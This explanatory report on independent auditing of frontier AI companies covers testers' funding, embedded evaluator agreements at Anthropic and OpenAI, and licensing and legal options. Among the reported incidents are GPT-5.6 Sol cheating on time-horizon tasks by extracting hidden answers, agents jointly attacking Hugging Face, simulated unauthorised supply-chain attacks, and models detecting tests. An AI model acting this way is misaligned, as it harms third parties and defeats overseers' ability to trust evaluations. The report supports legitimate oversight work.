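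The American institute then arranged to develop tests with Scale AI, a private company, according to the company's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. Developers could have Scale run the tests and then choose whether to share the results with the government. This would spare the government the expense of building its own facilities, but a developer could keep a bad result private. CAISI can test open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro without anyone's permission.

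Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested more than 30 systems in its first two years, according to Longterm Wiki. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) describes tests of hacking, biology, chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people. The institute found that safeguards were improving but every system remained vulnerable. In September 2026 it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install.

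That finding is useful because it compares successive models in the same kind of simulation, but it doesn't measure how often the model would attack anyone in ordinary use.

### Money, staff and chips

METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. Its largest known grant that year was about $17 million of a $38 million award for work with RAND, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). That is more than the year's contributions, so some of the money evidently arrived later. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. UK AISI says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing.

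These sums are large for testers but small compared with what developers spend. Anthropic pays as much as $41 million a day to rent the Colossus 1 data centre. At that rate, METR's contributions for all of 2024 would have covered eight hours of rent, its 2026 commitments less than two days, and the British institute's annual budget about two days.

The institute shares Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer with universities and small companies, and the whole machine has less than 0.5% of the computing power that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The institute is also short of staff if Stein and colleagues are right that a public auditor for a market the size of the United States would need hundreds of people.

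CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes METR, Apollo Research and the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce as part of a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, with no settled way of funding the work that companies now want from them. OpenAI has since chosen all three, along with the interpretability company Goodfire, to assess its models and safeguards, and Apollo is due to spend four months inside OpenAI, according to Mother Jones.

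METR took part in most of the exercises described here. It reviewed Anthropic's reports, studied four companies' internal agents, helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and tested new models before release. A developer that wants a second opinion may find that METR, the obvious candidate, has already reviewed the work. If METR tends to miss some kind of problem, that could affect what the public believes about several companies.

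### What one investigation costs

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues free computing credits, and they estimate that they used about $400,000 worth in six days. If each of the three experts cost an assumed $2,000 a day, the staff would have cost $36,000 for those six days, and computing would have made up 92% of the total. Preparation and writing took longer than the visits, but even if all three had worked full time for the four weeks between the agreement and publication, the staff would have cost $120,000 and computing would still have made up 77% of the total.

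The computing cost about $310 per transcript. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments, and the investigators examined those that used the message board. Examining 20,000 transcripts at the same rate would cost about $6 million, nearly half of the contributions METR received for 2024. This estimate is rough because much of the computing was used to trace messages between agents, and the credits may have cost OpenAI less than their listed price.

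Tests of dangerous skills can be expensive too. The British institute warned in July that low-budget tests may understate how good a model is at hacking, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A tester that runs out of money may therefore report that a model is safer than it is. The institute has released a tool that stops a test once its estimate is precise enough, which leaves more computing power for questions that remain uncertain.

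Evaluators get their computing from developers, governments and donors. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that METR doesn't pay for all the computing it uses on companies' products, and has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. The British institute can use public machines. Epoch AI received $600,000 for computing from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in July 2026, according to its *Funders* page. That would pay for one and a half investigations like the one at OpenAI.

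Outside experts often find time harder to get than money, and a bigger budget doesn't make up for having only a few days to design a test, run it and understand the results. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models' knowledge of biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra model in five working days and received four. The voluntary standard it follows says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio had to narrow its assessment. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

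Each new tester also needs good security. METR (2026) reports that in May 2026 hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed its systems and tried to deceive its staff. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The British institute has reported that an agent did something unauthorised during a routine hacking test. Adding testers, like adding developers, therefore creates more places where a thief can attack or an experiment can go wrong, though testers usually don't hold the models' weights.

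### When two testers examine the same thing

Testers seldom answer the same question about the same model, so there is little evidence on how often they agree. SecureBio tested Astra's knowledge of biology, and the British institute tested its behaviour in simulated attacks. These tests covered different subjects, so neither could reveal a mistake in the other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) points out that testers design their studies differently and have no technical standards to follow, which makes their results hard to compare.

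OpenAI and outside investigators published separate reports on the Hugging Face incident on the same day. OpenAI's was 37 pages long and the investigators' was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Agreement between the reports would be weak evidence that their findings are correct, because both used OpenAI's data and OpenAI used the investigators' findings in writing its report. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

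Even one tester can reach very different answers from the same data. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. The model cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden answers. The result depended on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
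|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably |

METR did not trust any of these figures. For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to just under six hours. Because its own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, METR relied partly on scores supplied by OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others.

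If two laboratories had each published one number for this model, the numbers might have differed by a factor of 20 without either laboratory making an error. A second tester would be most useful here if both testers published their data and counting rules, so that readers could find the source of a disagreement.

The best evidence that a second reviewer helps comes from METR's work at Anthropic. One of Anthropic's own teams was already reviewing the 2025 sabotage report when METR's questions led the company to correct its account of training. In 2026 METR twice accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found faults in the argument for it. Those faults matter because Anthropic may reuse the argument for a more dangerous model, and the conclusion could then be wrong. METR could not stop a release in any of these cases, but it gave Anthropic specific things to fix.

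### What testers can't yet measure

Anthropic's models now do so well on its best task-based tests of automated research that the tests no longer show the limits of the models' abilities. Harder tests take longer to build and run, and models may improve again before the tests are ready.

Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in an open statement that researchers were losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when the models believe nobody is watching. METR raised the same doubt about Anthropic's alignment tests of Opus 4.6 and noticed some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed.

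Groups of agents are even harder to test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations are less accurate for a system of several agents than for one model, because more things can vary. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, said afterwards that researchers lacked good ways to understand and oversee what many agents are doing together. Testing each agent separately might not have predicted the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents did things together that a single agent probably could not have done.

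Testers have more success with narrower claims. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks to serve some goal far beyond the task. But he says it is very hard to learn much from test results about how models behave outside the test settings.

Better behaviour in future tests could be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaves much less, it may be safer, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional test before release can't distinguish between the two, because doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

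## Who chooses, pays and licenses the auditors of AI companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving a few outside evaluators some of that internal access. Anthropic admitted a team from METR in October, and OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. Each developer picked its own evaluators and negotiated the terms with them. Letting the audited company choose has led to lenient verdicts in other industries, so it matters a great deal what these evaluators may see, whom they may question and what they may publish.

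Evaluators wanted to work inside the companies because tests just before a release can come too late. By then, a misaligned model might already have started a rogue deployment or tampered with its successor, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Much of the risk also depends on how well a company monitors its agents and responds to warnings, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. Apollo also says that the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it.

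### Anthropic's evaluators

METR has wider access at Anthropic than any of OpenAI's assessors have at OpenAI. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk evaluators. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. The METR employees can't see customer data, privileged conversations with lawyers or model architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify that.

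METR can publish its analysis of risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories that the agreement sets in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what the passage contained. It did so in November about the redactions to its report on Anthropic's pace.

Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom than METR. It sorts evaluators into three tiers, with only METR in the top tier, according to Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Evaluators in the middle tier can also publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

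Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks it counts against Anthropic, because banks get teams of resident examiners with rotating staff and decades of practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and wants more embedded evaluators as models become more capable. Bank examiners also work for the regulator, so a bank can't choose them or send them away.

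Four weeks earlier, on 18 September, Anthropic had announced a very different evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes a promise of access "comparable to an employee's", which would let Faculty watch models in training and speak directly to staff. Anthropic said it was still working out the details. Since METR is alone in the top tier, Accenture has apparently ended up with less access. The deal isn't exclusive, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers.

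### OpenAI's four assessors

In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company divided the work among four organisations:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed.
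- Transluce will judge the quality of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models after training.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

METR can set its own priorities, but only within that one training run. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a broader assessment of the company's monitoring, but they have not yet settled its scope.

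According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to assess four claims. OpenAI maintains that training did not encourage its models to subvert oversight, that strong tests don't provoke them to try, that they have not tried during internal use, and that any reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. Apollo has worked with OpenAI before on training meant to prevent scheming. That experience should help Apollo know where to look, but it may also have to judge methods it helped to test.

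Apollo will publish two reports. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter, thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for a week, but OpenAI won't confirm it and Apollo can't find the records, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

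For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will work at OpenAI with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and will read the models' raw chains of thought. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish a record of what it requested and received. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

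Transluce controls the text of its report, but it can't publish results about internal-only models. This could keep the most important findings from the public, since OpenAI has stronger models internally than it has released. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. The committee sits above the company's managers but is still part of OpenAI's governance.

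| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk evaluators | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected alignment tests |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Pre-approved employees; others only after OpenAI knows | Pre-approved researchers |
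| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | No veto | Two reports; limits on what employees reveal | Own report; nothing on internal-only models |

All three evaluators can tell the public when restrictions have affected their conclusions, which Apollo calls meta-transparency. This makes it harder for a developer to present a narrow review as a full one, but only if readers check the list of limitations as well as the headline.

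### Altman's promise

Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September, but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, thinks OpenAI's agreements fall well short of that. She says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's Slack, where staff discuss their work. She thinks employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

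OpenAI also gave METR less access than METR wanted. In October, METR had proposed that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally get the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that its agreement is narrower than METR's proposal. The magazine also objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor. Different terms suit different tasks, but varying the terms makes it harder to tell whether a developer gives its toughest critics the least access.

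Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible organisations, but agrees that it has not kept Altman's promise. He notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. Anthropic has named that check as one of the purposes of embedding. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI listed four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow in September. One of the principles gives the company time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but is harder to justify for a finding about how managers behave.

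Still, the new terms are better than OpenAI's old ones, because they let an evaluator publish an unfavourable conclusion without the company's permission, even if it can't publish all the evidence. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that evaluators needed its approval to publish pre-release findings and that it had the final say over what its own safety documents included about their work. As recently as June 2026, METR said that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had reviewed and approved its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

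The disagreement over access became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was not giving evaluators the access it had committed to and had interpreted the scope as covering only part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and was trying to influence ongoing negotiations. Chen said the evaluators had OpenAI's largest training run, transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could request more.

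According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), neither man identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so it isn't clear how much they disagree. But even on Chen's account, evidence from one training run could hardly settle Apollo's claim about internal use, because internal use involves other models and many projects. Nightingale expects Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Only OpenAI could resolve the dispute over scope, which was still going on more than two weeks after it and Apollo announced the assessment.

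### Three dismissals

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

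The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. According to Mowshowitz, all three had worked closely on the METR investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

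Balesni recalls seeing outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access during the week of the dismissals. Balesni asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. The three later criticised the November agreements for making it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted.

OpenAI may have had a legitimate rule about sensitive information, and someone may really have broken it, but the effect on outside evaluation could be much the same either way. An employee without prior approval can approach Apollo's team, but Apollo must then involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. After October, an employee with something awkward to report has good reason to keep quiet. Clear written protection for staff who speak to evaluators would help, and a developer would give up little by offering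 it if its evaluators are already bound by confidentiality agreements.

### Money and commercial ties

On the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, called in an open letter for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the signatories set three minimum conditions. Frontier companies should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment or reward depend on what it finds.

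Accenture has trouble meeting the condition about other business. It earns money by helping companies and governments use AI, and in December 2025 it formed a joint group with Anthropic to bring Claude to its clients. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Anthropic is also funding the evaluation directly. Even if the payments don't depend on the findings, Accenture knows that Anthropic can choose another evaluator next time if it is dissatisfied.

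Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. That averages $200 million a year from each, nearly three times METR's recent funding commitments. Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that in the long run the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

METR accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, and it was planning to fund its work at Anthropic itself. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, and others have still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Donors can also have interests in the industry, so refusing companies' money doesn't remove every conflict. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI will cover computing and provide equipment and office space. The lack of payment gives OpenAI less influence over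 Transluce's finances, but it could still delay the work by being slow to provide computing.

Goodfire will publish some findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The sale would have given OpenAI ownership of one of its four assessors.

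A pooled fund could pay for a good deal of auditing without burdening developers much. A 0.2% levy on a developer with $50 billion in revenue would raise $100 million a year, more than METR's commitments. But pooling would not be enough if each developer could still choose which auditor received its share. A public body might have to assign auditors by expertise, and it would need to explain its choices.

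### Four levels of assurance

Two audits that find no serious problem can deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which would indicate how much an auditor was able to learn.

| Level | What an auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Whether claims about a particular system hold up, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and a baseline for all frontier developers |
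| AAL-2 | How well the company manages its risks as a whole, with more private evidence and less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The same, across the full range of systems and processes, taking fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

If a developer claims that it monitors all its internal agents, an auditor at the lowest level might test the monitor on transcripts the company supplied. At AAL-2 the auditor might also interview engineers and compare the list of monitored agents with records of how the company allocates its computing. At AAL-3 it might search the company's systems for agents that appear on no list. At AAL-4 it would have to rule out falsified records and hidden data centres. Auditors don't yet have dependable ways to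 do that, so Brundage and colleagues want funders and developers to pay for research on the top two levels and try them out early.

METR's position at Anthropic seems close to AAL-2, since it can follow internal decisions and talk freely to staff, though six people can't examine the whole company. Transluce's review is nearer to AAL-1 because it focuses on tests OpenAI selected. A developer could honestly describe both as independent embedded assessments, so customers and officials would learn more from a published level than from the word "embedded".

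Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. If a developer replaced its monitoring system, for instance, an audit of the old one would no longer count. A serious incident or a new release would trigger another review, and automated checks would cover the parts of the system that change every day.

### Accrediting auditors and inspecting their work

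Brundage and colleagues would let evaluators and their partners start an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. A group such as SecureBio could qualify to examine biological risks without expertise in hacking or corporate governance. For a full audit, several specialists could form a consortium or work as subcontractors to one lead auditor. This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, provided somebody remains responsible for anything the specialists don't cover.

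To prevent conflicts of interest, auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when staff move between auditing and industry. OpenAI's November announcement also includes rules on disclosure and cooling-off periods, but a company can relax rules it wrote itself. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients, but do not choose one in their main recommendations.

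Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the one that has inspected American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. They chose a non-profit to combine public authority with the private sector's speed. The body would have to watch for auditors who are lenient or merely work through a checklist. It would need some of the same expertise as the auditors, so it would compete with them for staff, at least at first.

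Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably gain business if auditing became compulsory or routine. That is a reason to examine the plan's details closely, but little reason to dismiss it, because these contributors also know better than almost anyone what developers withhold from auditors.

Governments could encourage audits without requiring them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that public agencies demand audits when they buy AI for sensitive uses, and that governments settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from ordinary policies. If insurers could exclude them, developers would need separate cover, and an insurer might demand an audit before selling it. Brundage and colleagues also propose legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith, provided auditors follow established practices. These measures would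 work best on companies that want public contracts or insurance, and a very rich developer could do without both.

### What the law requires

European rules come closest to giving a regulator its own access to AI models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, which means the developer can't pick lenient ones.

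Most developers are expected to show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that it doesn't define the term. They find that evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time, and they propose a common set of access levels so that a regulator could ask for a specific level. The code also excuses a developer from using outside evaluators if it searches early for qualified ones and can't find any, so a shortage of auditors could let developers lawfully go without them.

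California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any. California also sued OpenAI in the week of the company's November announcement, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case proceeds, the state can seek internal documents that OpenAI would never have to show an invited evaluator. But lawsuits are slow, and this one concerns incidents that have already happened.

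On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Washington. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). They also objected that it would override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording.

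Amodei has since called for licensed testers. This is a significant change from the draft, because a public authority could refuse to license an evaluator that lacked skill or depended too heavily on developers. Neither version alone would stop a developer from choosing the most accommodating evaluator on the approved list, just as state licensing did not stop garages in New York from competing for drivers.

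### Few auditors, many or one

Licensing would improve the average auditor but might leave very few of them. In the earlier example of auditor shopping, five auditors each had a 10% chance of passing a dangerous product by mistake. Suppose strict licensing leaves two auditors, each with a 5% chance of making that mistake. If a developer can consult them all privately and publish only the best verdict, licensing cuts the chance that the product passes from 41% to about 10%. If every auditor has to publish and one failing verdict is enough to stop the product, licensing raises that chance from 0.001% to 0.25%. These figures again assume that auditors make mistakes independently, but they suggest that strict licences are most useful where developers choose their auditors, as they do now.

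Auditors are also scarce. METR works inside Anthropic and has an agreement with OpenAI, and it would be even harder to replace if it obtained a demanding licence that others failed to get. Prosecutors and regulators found large accounting firms difficult to punish because they, too, were hard to replace. Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. Specialist licences would let small organisations enter the field sooner, and a provisional licence could let a new auditor work alongside an experienced one before signing reports alone.

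Each additional auditor also gives more people access to valuable secrets. The greater danger is probably that an evaluator working for several rivals could carry ideas from one to another, even by accident, or that a thief who broke into it might obtain secrets from all of them. The number of people is probably a smaller risk, because developers already trust thousands of employees. If two organisations each placed six people with each of five developers, 60 outsiders would have deep access.

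METR (2026) tries to restrict access to sensitive information by giving information one of six confidentiality levels and separating sensitive projects, so that only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see what it produces. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interrogations. At Anthropic, even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects can't see the embedded team's material. These precautions might prevent a researcher who noticed the same dangerous pattern at two companies from telling a colleague, although spotting such patterns is one of the main advantages of an evaluator that knows several developers.

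Earlier in 2026, before attackers probed its systems, METR also lost a key to public models in a theft. Auditors can reduce the security risk by working on a developer's premises and machines, as the embedded teams do. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. An auditor would then have to trust the summary, which is difficult when the model that writes it may share the audited system's faults.

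A single government tester would prevent companies from shopping for auditors and limit the number of people with access, but it wouldn't necessarily see more. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem found in GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards, but Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version. The institute had the expertise but depended on OpenAI for access. It would need a legal right to test the final version and enough time to do so before release.

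That right would also give a sole official tester power over every developer. The tester could delay a company that had displeased the government, or approve a model that the government badly wanted to use. The Pentagon was already prepared to penalise Anthropic over the uses of its models, and a tester that answered to the same president would give the government another way to do so. Secrecy would make such abuse hard to detect, since few people outside the agency could check the technical reasons for its decisions.

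Dividing the work would reduce this danger. A public agency could license auditors, assign them to developers and pay them from a levy, while several private organisations carried out the audits and published their own conclusions. A developer could challenge an assignment or a finding in court. The agency would still decide who got the work, so auditors might learn to please officials instead of clients. One safeguard would be to give each auditor a fixed term of several years and require the agency to publish its reasons for ending a term early.
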